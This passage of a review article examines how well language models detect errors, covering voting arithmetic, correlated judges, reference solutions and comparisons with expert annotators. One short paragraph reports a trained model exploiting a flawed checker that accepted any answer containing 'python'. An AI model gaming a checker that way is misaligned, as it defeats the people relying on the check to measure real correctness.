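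A false statement gives the reader something specific to check. To notice an omission, the reader has to work out what the response should have contained and then look for it. Every sentence in the response may be true, as in a proof that leaves out a case. Readers also fill in small gaps without noticing, and Park and colleagues note that some participants may have thought a missing step was too obvious to state. In that case, it is debatable whether the omission is an error.

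This explanation suggests that a list of things to look for should help, and for models it did. With a general request to find errors, detection of omissions was 31%, with false alarms on 20% of the unaltered reasoning. A prompt that described the types of error raised detection to 79% without adding false alarms, which increases d′ from about 0.3 to 1.6. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions reached 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%, so d′ fell back to about 1.3. Naming omissions as one possible problem worked better than telling the model to hunt for them. (The paper is inconsistent about which prompt produced the main results, so the 30–68% in the table may understate what the models can do.)

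The participants were not experts, and moral reasoning leaves more room for disagreement about which steps are necessary than a medical report does. But the models also had trouble with omissions in radiology, even when they had a complete report to compare with.

### Counting errors in radiology reports

Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, gave models a reference report and a candidate report on the same scan and asked them to count the clinically significant errors in the candidate. The models could check the candidate against the reference, but they had to look both for findings that appear only in the candidate, which may be false, and for findings that the candidate omits.

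On chest X-ray reports in which experts had counted between 1 and 12 errors, most models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, overcounted when there were fewer than six errors and undercounted when there were more. GPT-4.1 mini came closest to the experts. Part of this pattern would appear even if the models counted as well as the experts. Experts make counting mistakes too, so the reports with their highest counts will include some that they overcounted, and a second, equally good count of those reports will be lower on average. For the reports with the lowest counts, a second count will be higher on average.

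The researchers also used GPT-4.1 to insert one, two or three errors of a single type into correct reports on many kinds of scan. The models found most of the false findings, but when two or three findings were missing, they undercounted them. An expert who read 100 of the altered reports considered 6 implausible, which is too few to explain why the models did worse on missing findings.

Undercounting does not change a yes-or-no detector's answer as long as the model finds at least one error. Overcounting could be more serious, because a model that flags three errors when there is one may also flag an error when there are none. The chest X-ray comparison included only reports with errors, so it cannot show how often this happens.

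## Whether voting, longer reasoning or a reference solution helps

Kamoi and colleagues tried three simple ways to improve the detectors in ReaLMistake, and none worked reliably. They took the majority of five verdicts from one detector, held a vote among three different models, and added checking steps to the prompt. Arithmetic explains much of the trouble with voting and predicts when voting should work.

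### The three attempts in ReaLMistake

The five-verdict vote covered three detectors and 50 of GPT-4's responses per task. The table gives F1 for a single verdict and for the vote.

| Detector | Maths: single / vote | Claim-checking: single / vote | Answerability: single / vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0125 | 74.5 / 83.0 | 22.9 / 27.8 | 23.5 / 18.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.2 / 82.4 | 67.9 / 61.8 | 52.2 / 51.2 |
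| Mixtral 8x7B | 63.0 / 64.2 | 82.4 / 75.4 | 41.7 / 44.0 |

GPT-4-0125's result with voting in maths looks promising but comes from very few responses. With voting, it found 22 of 29 errors, up from 19 with a single verdict, and raised two false alarms instead of three. The gain had a p-value below 0.1, but about one in nine comparisons should reach that level by chance. The vote also used a higher temperature (more randomness in the output) than the single verdict, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of voting. In the other two tasks, GPT-4-0125 found one more error in one and one fewer in the other.

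Taking a majority vote among models made recall much worse. The vote combined 12 verdicts per response, from Llama 2 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen 1.5 72B, each with all four prompts. On GPT-4's responses, single verdicts caught on average 45% of the errors in maths, 48% in claim-checking and 39% in answerability, while the majority vote caught 25%, 28% and 17%. On Llama 2's answerability responses, the majority vote caught one of 130 errors.

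False alarms also fell, but not by enough to offset the drop in recall. In maths, Youden's J (recall minus the false alarm rate), calculated from the published figures, is about 0.12 for the vote, compared with 0.30, 0.16 and 0.15 for the three models alone. In the other two tasks, the models could barely distinguish erroneous responses from correct ones, so the vote had little useful information to combine.

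Written checking steps greatly changed some detectors' performance, as the earlier recall figures showed, but not in a consistent direction. Across 12 detectors, three tasks and two sources of responses, F1 rose in 27 cases and fell in 44. Gemma 7B's F1 rose in all six of its cases, while Gemini 1.0 Pro's fell by 15 to 30 points in all six. The steps only spelled out what a detector already has to do, so they may have acted mainly as another rewording of the prompt.

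### The arithmetic of voting

The case for voting goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters decide independently and each is right more often than not, a majority is right more often than any one of them, and larger groups do better still. For five voters who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

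The three terms cover the cases in which five, four and three voters are right. With p = 0.7 they are 0.168, 0.360 and 0.309, which add up to 84%.

By the same formula, majority voting lowers the detection rate when each detector usually misses. If each of five detectors catches an error with probability 12%, at least three of them catch it only 1.4% of the time. The table shows how two voting rules change several detection rates.

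| Chance that one detector flags the response | Majority of five flags it | At least one of five flags it |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 99.8% |
| 12% | 1.4% | 47% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 41% |
| 1% | 0.001% | 5% |

A majority vote among independent copies of a detector moves its recall and false alarm rate further from 50%. This improves a detector that flags more than half of the erroneous responses and fewer than half of the correct ones. GPT-4-0125 had a recall of 12% in claim-checking, so a majority vote would flag almost no erroneous responses. Flagging a response when any of five copies flags it would raise that recall to 47%, but it would raise a false alarm rate of 1% to 5%, or one of 10% to 41%.

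GPT-4-0125's maths result fits this formula. Maths was the only task where the model's recall was above half (65.5%). The formula predicts that a vote of five would raise it to 77%, and it rose to 76%. But Mixtral's recall in claim-checking fell from 90% to 84%, where the formula predicts a rise. Each task had only about 30 errors, so neither result is strong evidence.

### When detectors make the same mistakes

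A real detector with 12% recall falls somewhere between two extremes. At one extreme, each attempt has a 12% chance of catching any given error, so more attempts catch more errors. At the other, the detector catches the same 12% of errors every time, so more attempts catch nothing new.

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information correlated answers contain:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

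Here k is the number of voters and φ is the average correlation between two voters' mistakes. The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much from item to item as the average of the k correlated votes. This number is k if φ is 0 and 1 if φ is 1, and it cannot exceed 1/φ however many voters there are.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise this above 2.6.

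The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where less than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases, so a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than it seems.

The panel did barely better than its best member (71.8%), and on two other sets of sentence pairs it did worse, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But nobody can identify the best member without an answer key. Someone choosing one of the nine models at random would expect to score their average, 67.5%, which is 4.5 points below the panel.

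Choosing models from different companies did not prevent shared mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar mistakes, with a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for two OpenAI models. Some of these shared "mistakes" may be reasonable readings, since people often disagree about these sentence pairs. But the same nine models also had only 2.0 effective votes when choosing the better of two responses in a test with fixed answers, so ambiguity cannot fully explain the overlap.

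Sampling one model repeatedly can add even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) sampled individual judge models up to five times on 419 pairs of responses. The correlation between a judge's mistakes across samples was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the formula above, five votes are worth about 1.0 independent votes for Qwen3 and 1.3 for MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 model chose correctly 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

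Yang and colleagues predicted such results well by assuming that each item has its own probability of a correct verdict. A high correlation means that most of these probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so another sample nearly always gives the same verdict. On this test, their prediction was typically off by 0.8 points, while one that assumed independent votes was off by 7.8 points.

Neither study tested error detection directly, so the exact correlations may differ for that task. A tester can measure them on a few hundred labelled responses before paying for a panel. Someone who needs only an overall error rate may do better to correct a model's estimate with a few human labels, as in the regression on feedback to programmers.

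### A vote that reduced false alarms

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, report a case where voting helped. An optimisation model states a planning problem in equations so that software can find the best plan, such as the cheapest mix of vans and trucks. The test had 60 models that matched their problem descriptions and 132 that were deliberately altered, for example by changing an "at most" limit to "at least". The detector, DeepSeek-V4-flash, read the description and the equations and answered "correct" or "incorrect".

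Taking the majority of five verdicts per item, instead of a single verdict, raised recall from 91.7% to 93.2% and lowered the false alarm rate from 20.0% to 11.7%. The majority vote flagged two more of the altered models and five fewer of the correct ones.

The two extra detections with voting are probably not an improvement. Of the 132 alterations, 24 make no practical difference. For example, doubling the cost formula leaves the cheapest plan unchanged. Excluding those 24, the published figures imply that the detector caught 105 of 108 alterations with or without voting. The benefit of voting was therefore the drop in false alarms from 12 to 7. This helps anyone who has to review every flag, though the size of the gain is uncertain with only 60 correct models.

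Li and Hai's result differs from the 2024 one mainly because their detector was much better before voting. Its recall was well above half and its false alarm rate well below half, so a majority vote could improve both. GPT-4-0125's recall was above half only in maths. The tasks also differ. Li and Hai's detector compared a short description with a compact set of equations, and people had designed the alterations, whereas ReaLMistake contains natural errors in ordinary text.

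The votes were still not independent. If they had been, five votes would have cut the false alarm rate to about 6% and the misses to less than 1%. Most of the false alarms in this test concerned fractional quantities, such as 2.5 vans, which the answer key allows but some readers would also consider errors. A model that treats fractional quantities as errors will probably flag them in all five samples, so voting can't remove the false alarm.

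### Longer reasoning

Hard2Verify, the set of olympiad solutions with labelled steps, provides good evidence that longer reasoning can help. Pandit and colleagues ran each open gpt-oss model at different reasoning settings and measured balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the success rates on correct and on wrong steps. Between the low and high settings, balanced F1 rose from 61.5 to 74.6 for the 120-billion-parameter model and from 59.7 to 70.9 for the 20-billion-parameter model. Majority voting over repeated runs of the smaller model had little effect.

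They suggest that checking a proof is sequential because each step depends on the ones before it. That is plausible. If a detector runs out of tokens before it finishes checking step 12, running it several times with the same limit will not help.

Longer reasoning did not always help. In Li and Hai's test, a version of the detector that reasoned at length raised false alarms on 30.0% of the correct models and had no higher recall than the five-sample vote. When Kohli had the nine models reason before answering instead of replying with one word, the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%, and the correlation between the models' mistakes rose from 0.39 to 0.46. A difficult proof contains more to work through than a pair of sentences, where a longer search for faults may only turn up unimportant objections. This explanation is a guess, since the three experiments also used different models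 and prompts.

### Giving the detector a reference solution

A reference solution lets the detector compare two texts instead of working everything out itself. In *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps Gemini 2.5 Pro grade proofs on a scale from 0 to 7. They used 90 of the model's own solutions to olympiad problems and a larger set of solutions by various models, taken from MathArena, a site that publishes human grades of such solutions.

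The system sorts the known solutions to a problem into groups and picks the group most similar to the proof being graded to use as a reference. In the simplest version, the model then grades the proof using that reference. In the longer versions, it first breaks the reference into main steps and writes a marking scheme. The "milestones" scheme awards points for each intermediate result that a proof establishes, regardless of method.

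The table gives the average error in points and the quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement with the human grades.

| What the grader has | MathArena: error / kappa | Olympiad problems: error / kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 2.32 / 0.36 | 1.76 / 0.43 |
| Similar reference solution | 2.27 / 0.42 | 1.58 / 0.55 |
| Reference and marking scheme | 1.49 / 0.67 | 1.26 / 0.70 |
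| Reference and "milestones" scheme | 1.26 / 0.73 | 1.20 / 0.71 |

The reference solution alone helped modestly, and most of the gain came with the marking scheme. Averaging repeated grades did not consistently improve most versions of the system, so the extra computation does not explain the gain.

The benefit is probably smaller for a yes-or-no detector than the table suggests. The grader without a reference already separated complete proofs from incomplete ones well. Its main fault was giving 3 or 4 points to proofs that deserved none, which does not change a verdict of "error". Mahdavi and colleagues conclude this from the distribution of grades rather than from recall and false alarm rates, so the size of any gain in detection is unknown.

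In the October 2026 olympiad grading study, some models also graded worse with a reference solution and marking scheme than without them. Often no reference exists. In ReaLMistake's maths task, every response is a newly invented problem, and in research, nobody has solved the problem yet.

### Rejecting on any objection

A tester who can accept more false alarms can reject a response if any run reports an error. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared this rule with majority voting on 300 graded olympiad proofs, using repeated runs of the same model. Majority voting had almost no effect, while rejecting a proof if any run reported an error kept improving results as the number of runs grew.

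The paper's best version checks smaller parts of the proof in each round instead of repeating the same check. The model first examines the whole proof. If it finds nothing, it examines each half separately with the full proof still in view, and then each quarter. It stops at the first objection, so proofs with obvious errors need few checks. Three rounds take at most seven checks per proof.

On the full set of 1,000 proofs, the method raised GPT-5 mini's recall from about 66% to 82% and its false alarm rate from 8% to 15%. The study counts valid proofs as the positive class, so these figures have been converted to treat flawed proofs as positive. Discrimination, measured by the signal detection statistic d′, rose only from about 1.8 to 1.9, so the method mostly lowered the threshold for rejecting a proof, though it cost less than longer reasoning with the same model.

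Some of the extra false alarms may have pointed to real errors. Huang and colleagues read a sample and classified the objections as critical, minor or nonsense.

| Detector | Critical error missed by the answer key | Minor flaw | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The reviewers had designed the method and could read the detector's argument, so they may have been convinced a little too easily. But that doesn't explain so large a contrast with Qwen3 30B. The any-objection rule may be considerably better than its measured false alarm rate suggests when the detector is strong, but with a weak detector the objections it collects are mostly bad.

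Barkallah and colleagues varied the number of runs to measure how much recall rises as false alarms increase. A user can then choose the number of runs that gives a suitable balance between the two.

### Protecting correct responses

Sometimes a false alarm is worse than a missed error. If a system generates hundreds of attempts at an open research problem and only one is right, rejecting that one loses the discovery. One way to reduce false alarms is to reject a response only if every run rejects it, the opposite extreme from the any-objection rule. A more flexible rule is to set a limit on the false alarm rate and maximize recall within it.

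Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested several detectors under such limits. In the voting method, the model gives 16 verdicts on each response, and the response is rejected if the share of "error" verdicts exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold protects more correct responses but lets more errors through. Beyond a certain point, more votes stopped helping, because they only make the estimate of how likely the model is to reject a response more precise, and the model is more likely to reject some correct proofs than some wrong ones.

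In their own method, the model first proposes possible errors in the whole solution and in its parts. In separate calls, it then judges whether each proposed error is unreal, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The method rejects a solution if the model judges any one proposed error serious in enough of its 16 judgments of that error. The table shows gpt-oss-120b's recall when at most 5% of correct solutions may be rejected.

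| Test set | One verdict | Vote of 16 | Propose, then judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 0% | 38.4% | 70.4% |
| Hard2Verify | 54.4% | 69.2% | 84.7% |
| Research problems | 0% | 35.9% | 58.0% |

A value of 0% means that the detector raised too many false alarms to meet the limit, so it could only accept everything. Voting helps here because it turns a yes-or-no verdict into a score with an adjustable threshold. Proposing objections and judging them in separate steps helps further, probably because deciding whether one stated objection is valid is easier than searching an entire proof for faults.

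These figures are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used for scoring. In practice, a tester would have to set the threshold on other labelled solutions, and the false alarm rate might change.

The saving in expert time can be large when correct solutions are rare. If a share v of the candidates is valid, the number that experts must read for each valid one they find is

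1 + (1 − v)(1 − recall) / (v × (1 − false alarm rate))

Suppose 1% of candidates are valid and the false alarm rate is 5%. Without a detector, experts would read 100 candidates per valid solution. With each method's recall on the Putnam set, they would read about 65 using the vote and about 32 using the two-part method.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

The right rule depends on how common errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Moving from one check to the any-objection method raised GPT-5 mini's recall by about 16 points and its false alarm rate by about 7. If half of the responses contain errors, the method catches more than two extra errors for every extra false alarm, which most users would accept. If only 5% contain errors, each extra error caught comes with about eight extra false alarms, so the method is worth using only if a missed error is more than eight times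 as bad as a false alarm.

A false alarm does little harm when it only triggers another attempt. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro revise its solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad until their detector found no more errors. The score rose from 13 to 22 points out of 42, but the process used nearly eight times as many tokens. One solution dropped from 6 points to 4, and six problems are too few to measure the gain precisely.

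Misses also do more harm than false alarms when a model learns from the verdicts. In an experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi, a model trained to write programs scored 20.8 with an unaltered checker. Two altered checkers had the same J of 0.3, but the model scored 16.0 with the one that mostly raised false alarms and 14.6 with the one that mostly missed errors.

Those mistakes were random. Consistent mistakes can be far more damaging, because a model trained with the checker can learn to exploit them. In another experiment in the survey, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. Repeated votes do not help against such mistakes, because the detector makes them on every run.

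## What the expert figure measures

Kamoi and colleagues report an average F1 of 95.7 for their experts on ReaLMistake. The figure comes from three annotators and 35 responses in each of six sets (three tasks, with responses from GPT-4 and from Llama 2). It is the main evidence that people were far better than detectors at finding these errors, so its reliability matters, as does what the experts had that the detectors lacked.

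### About 200 verdicts

The experts' average F1 combines a mean of 99.4 on Llama 2's responses with a mean of 92.0 on GPT-4's, which were harder to judge. Llama 2's errors were often crude, and about 80% of its responses contain an error, which raises anyone's F1. The score on GPT-4's responses is the better guide to how well people find errors in a good model's work.

On GPT-4's maths problems, the published percentages imply that the experts found 18 of 22 errors and raised no false alarms on 12 correct responses. (This adds up to 34 responses rather than 35, perhaps because one expert answered "not sure".) With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 60% to 95%. If experts never raise false alarms on this task, the corresponding range for F1 is about 75 to 97. The best detector had a recall of 59.5% and an F1 of 70.9, so on this set alone the true gap could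 be small.

The result is much clearer when the three GPT-4 sets are combined. The experts found 58 of 66 errors (88%, with an interval of roughly 78% to 94%) and flagged 2 of 37 correct responses. On the same three tasks, GPT-4-0125 found 28% of the errors and Claude 3 Opus found 34%. The difference is too large to be explained by chance in which responses were chosen. The percentages are also consistent with a single expert verdict per response, so the test provides little information about how much experts differ.

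### What the experts had and the detectors lacked

Kamoi and colleagues dropped 3.8% of cases, either because the response had some other fault, such as bad grammar, or because its correctness was a matter of opinion. This helped the experts a little. If they had got every dropped case wrong, their average accuracy would have fallen from about 95% to 91%.

Training probably helped the three baseline annotators more. The annotators who made the answer key practised on at least five difficult cases per task and got feedback until they understood the rules. They also had nine pages of instructions that the detectors did not get, and some of the rules in them are hard to guess. For example, an unnatural, unnecessary step in a maths solution counts as a reasoning error even if the arithmetic is right. If the baseline annotators came from the same team, which seems likely, they shared these conventions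 with the people who wrote the key. This would widen the gap between them and the detectors on borderline cases, but nobody has measured by how much.

The six minutes per response is the time experts spent making the answer key. Kamoi and colleagues give no separate time for the baseline test. Six minutes of careful reading is an advantage over a detector that writes one short explanation, but simple ways of having the 2024 detectors do more work, such as giving five verdicts instead of one, did not reliably help them.

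A second annotator verified each label in the key. This is a weaker safeguard than two independent labels, because a verifier who can see the first label may accept it too easily. Any remaining mistakes in the key lower the measured scores of both experts and detectors, though not necessarily by the same amount.

Search matters only for the answerability questions, where annotators had instructions to check all the information against Wikipedia or another reliable source, and the detectors had no search. It is unclear from the description of the baseline test whether those experts could look things up, though they probably could if they followed the same instructions. Part of the gap in this task may therefore come from differences in access to facts. That part could be large, given how much search helped newer models with outdated claims.

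The other two tasks don't require looking anything up. In claim-checking, the prompt gave GPT-4-0125 the same evidence the experts had, but the model found 12% of the errors and the experts found 95%. Better conditions for the detectors would have narrowed the overall gap, but it is hard to see how they could have closed the gap in claim-checking.

### When the answer key is wrong

An expert's score is a rate of agreement with other experts. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 responses contain an error and the annotators who write the answer key notice 40 of them. A detector that flags exactly those 50 gets a precision of 80%, because its ten extra finds count as false alarms under the key. A second expert who flags only the same 40 as the annotators gets a perfect score, so the detector appears worse than the expert although it is more accurate. Mistakes in the key therefore lower the score most for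 a judge whose own mistakes differ from the annotators'.

Labeling mistakes cannot explain why the detectors in ReaLMistake missed so many errors. In claim-checking, GPT-4-0125 missed about 78 of the 88 errors in GPT-4's responses. Most of those labels would have to be wrong to account for the misses, yet the baseline experts agreed with 21 of the 22 they checked. Labeling mistakes could more easily account for some of the false alarms, such as those of Claude 3 Opus.

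Models have exposed many wrong labels in other datasets. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) took 160 examples from each of four published datasets whose labels record whether a text is consistent with a source. They ran four models on every example, each with four zero-shot prompts, and averaged the probabilities the models gave to the two possible answers. Where the result contradicted the published label, two of the paper's authors re-examined the example without seeing the label or the models' answer.

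| Dataset | Models contradicted the label | Experts found the label wrong | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 63 | 27 | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 55 | 34 | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 36 | 10 | 28% |

In one example, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the generated text reads "She is the nominee in 2016." The published label was "inconsistent", but the models assigned "consistent" a probability of 98%, and the experts also judged the text consistent.

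The experts sided with the models in 84 of 182 disagreements with the key (46%), and in more than two thirds of those where the models' confidence was above 95%. A disagreement is therefore worth checking, but unless the models are very confident, the mistake is roughly as likely to be theirs as the key's.

Correcting the labels raised models' measured performance by up to 15%. This probably makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because the experts re-examined only the labels that disagreed with the models' combined answer. Every correction moved the labels towards that answer. Where the models agreed with a wrong label, it stayed uncorrected and their answer still counts as right.

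Expert-checked mathematics has the same problem, as Huang and colleagues found when they read GPT-5's apparent false alarms on olympiad proofs.

### FindTheFlaws

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, compared experts and models in a much wider range of subjects. They assembled five datasets of long answers, some correct and some flawed:

- Adversarial MedQA has GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions, most of which it got wrong. These errors are natural.
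- GPQA Diamond Plus pairs correct solutions to very hard science questions with deceptive ones. GPT-4 drafted the deceptive solutions, and experts usually revised them to make the errors subtler.
- Modified TheoremQA has solutions in mathematics, science and finance. GPT-4 inserted the errors and the researchers reviewed them.
- Python650 has programming problems, half with a correct human solution and half with a solution into which GPT-4 had put a bug. It also includes arguments for and against each solution.
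- CELS has arguments by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language with strict grammar. At least two experts reviewed every sentence.

The first task is to label an item "correct" or "flawed". The second is to describe the error in a flawed item, and another model judges whether the description matches an expert's. The later version, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), added newer models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The table gives its results as percentages for the Python programs and for every test with human scores on both tasks. The models' accuracy on the first task is calculated from published F1 scores and may be off by about a percentage point.

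| Material | Verdict accuracy: experts / best model | Error named: experts / best model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 58 / 96 | 34 / 80 |
| Python programs | 98 / 98 | – |
| Arguments about programs | 92 / 98 | 60 / 77 |
| Law | 90 / 90 | 59 / 82 |
| Lojban | 92 / 92 | 87 / 87 |
| Surgery | 91 / 91 | 85 / 82 |

The best model matched or beat the experts in nearly every comparison. The experts were three points ahead at naming errors in surgery, but that lead is based on only 39 flawed sentences.

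Lojban was the only subject in which experts clearly beat every model in the 2025 version. A Lojban expert flagged 87% of the flawed sentences and 1% of the correct ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, flagged 92% and 30%, so it found slightly more errors but raised far more false alarms. In the 2026 version, o3 matched the expert on both tasks, while the other models still did much worse.

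The models' large lead on the medical questions is weak evidence that they have more medical knowledge than clinicians. The baseline is one clinician per question, and these clinicians flagged only 44% of the flawed answers. Recchia and colleagues set aside the 97 of the 319 original questions on which neither of the two clinicians who reviewed GPT-4's answer chose the exam's official answer. Most of the clinicians trained in Britain and the exam is American, so some disagreements may reflect differences in national practice. The questions are also public, so the models may have been trained on the official answers.

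Filtering played a larger role in CELS than in ReaLMistake. CELS excluded sentences on which its reviewers disagreed, about a fifth of those in law and surgery. In a sample of 204 surgical sentences, the two reviewers agreed on 168 (82%), and a majority of three other clinicians matched their label on 91% of those. The rise from 82% to 91% comes partly from taking a majority and partly from leaving out the hard sentences. Experts and models both benefit from this filter, so the results give little evidence of which would do better on the excluded sentences.

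The science and TheoremQA datasets have no human scores. The 2026 version's "expert baseline" for them is o3, given both the correct and flawed solutions. With both, o3's choice of the first error in the science solutions matched the expert's 79% of the time. The best model given only the flawed solution reached 69%, which suggests that the models were still missing errors they could have recognised.

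The hardest items were arguments that reached the right conclusion about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of them, and the human programmers did so in 26%. This human score measures one programmer's agreement with another, so it could be low because the programmers missed flaws or because they noticed different ones.

### Paid code reviewers against CriticGPT

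In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI study, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) gave their human reviewers unusually good conditions. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors reviewed it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each example, and could run the code and consult manuals.

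CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. OpenAI had trained it for this task with human ratings of critiques, most of them critiques of code with inserted bugs, so it was not a zero-shot detector. ChatGPT, which received only a prompt and no such training, also caught many more bugs than the reviewers. Its result, from the same year as ReaLMistake, is the one relevant to zero-shot detection.

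Contractors who inserted a bug were supposed to confirm that a model critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. This selected for bugs that models find hard, so the test was not tilted towards the models. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' poor results mainly to short reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They add that some people could surely outperform the models. So the models beat a representative group of paid reviewers, who are easier to beat than the best available programmers.

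A count of inserted bugs found also does not penalise invented bugs or trivial complaints, and the models produced more of both than people did. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete or add to them, they wrote more thorough reviews than they did alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT produced by itself. If false alarms are a serious problem, this combination looks better than either a person or the model alone.

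McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first human rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person read the answer together with the critique. In 24% of these cases, that person agreed the problem made the answer substantially worse. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. This shows that a single human rater can overlook substantial problems, although the comparison is not quite even, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had objected to, and a confident critique can persuade a reader.

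### Measuring models against expert labels alone

Some comparisons with experts involve no new human work. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 200 items from each of five expert-labelled datasets in finance, law and biomedicine. The models did general labelling, such as deciding whether a central bank's statement signals higher or lower interest rates. They received the full annotation guidelines, which ReaLMistake's detectors did not.

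Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, had the highest average accuracy, about 73%. Its accuracy ranged from 86.5% on contract clauses to 46.5% on classifying passages of court decisions by which of seven functions they serve. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step lowered their average accuracy slightly. Letting three models discuss their answers helped, though Claude rarely changed its answer even when it was wrong.

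Tseng and colleagues conclude that models fall short of human experts and cannot directly replace them. They may well be right that models cannot replace experts, but the experiment does not measure how far short the models fall, because the experts' labels are the answer key and so the experts score 100% by definition. A new expert with the same guidelines would score lower, perhaps much lower on the court decisions, where the models' accuracy of below 50% could reflect vague categories as well as weak models. Tseng and colleagues decided against recruiting new annotators because the original ones were highly selected and the comparison might be unfair. That worry is reasonable, but a 27-point shortfall is hard to interpret without a new annotator's score to compare it with.

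A model's accuracy against an expert key is hard to interpret without knowing how experts score on the same task. In MEDEC, two doctors did the task and scored 80% and 72%. Without those scores, a model at 70% would have looked far from expert level.

### Experts, crowd workers and ordinary users

"Expert" covers very different people in these studies. Annotating ReaLMistake requires no specialist knowledge, so its annotators were experts mainly in the rules of the task. The doctors and lawyers in *FindTheFlaws* had specialist knowledge. McAleese and colleagues' contractors were somewhere between experts and crowd workers, as they were experienced programmers but had not always used the library in question.

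Crowd workers do small paid tasks online, often with little training. Their labels are cheap, and researchers usually combine several per item. Nahum and colleagues deliberately recruited crowd workers with less training, and found that models labelled about as well as the traditional methods they tested, or better. Beating such workers is useful for labelling a large dataset at low cost. It does not show that a model can replace a specialist, especially since many crowd workers are inattentive, as the study of hotel advertisements showed.

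Comparing a detector with ordinary users instead of experts sets a different standard. People often ask a model questions they can't answer themselves, and most will not spend six minutes looking for mistakes in the reply. A detector with 30% recall and very few false alarms would be a poor replacement for ReaLMistake's experts, but it could still usefully warn users who would otherwise check nothing.

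### What a fair comparison would need

A comparison with experts can test whether a model judges the same information as well as an expert does, or whether replacing the expert would make the results worse in practice. These two questions are easy to confuse. For the first, the model and the expert should have the same instructions and the same access to search. For the second, each should work as it normally would, the expert with colleagues and reference books and the model with search, code and repeated attempts. Giving them equal time makes little sense in either case, because a model can read in seconds what takes a person several minutes. It is probably better to hold cost per item equal.

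The experts and the detector should also have the same information about the test. During the work on Adversarial MedQA, Recchia and colleagues began telling the clinicians that the model got only 20% of these questions right. One clinician, who worked on every question, then agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the official answers more often (58%, up from 46%). The others did not change noticeably. Instructions can evidently change a person's threshold for reporting an error, as they do a detector's, so a prompt that hints at errors should go to both or to neither.

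ReaLMistake would suit such a test. New experts could work from the detectors' single paragraph, and then a second group of experts and the detectors could both work from the nine pages. A separate panel, blind to who gave each verdict, should settle every disagreement with the key and recheck a sample of the agreements to catch shared mistakes. If experts find about 90% of the errors, measuring their recall to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 140 erroneous responses. At GPT-4's error rate, that means about 225 responses, or some 22 hours of work for one expert at six minutes per response.
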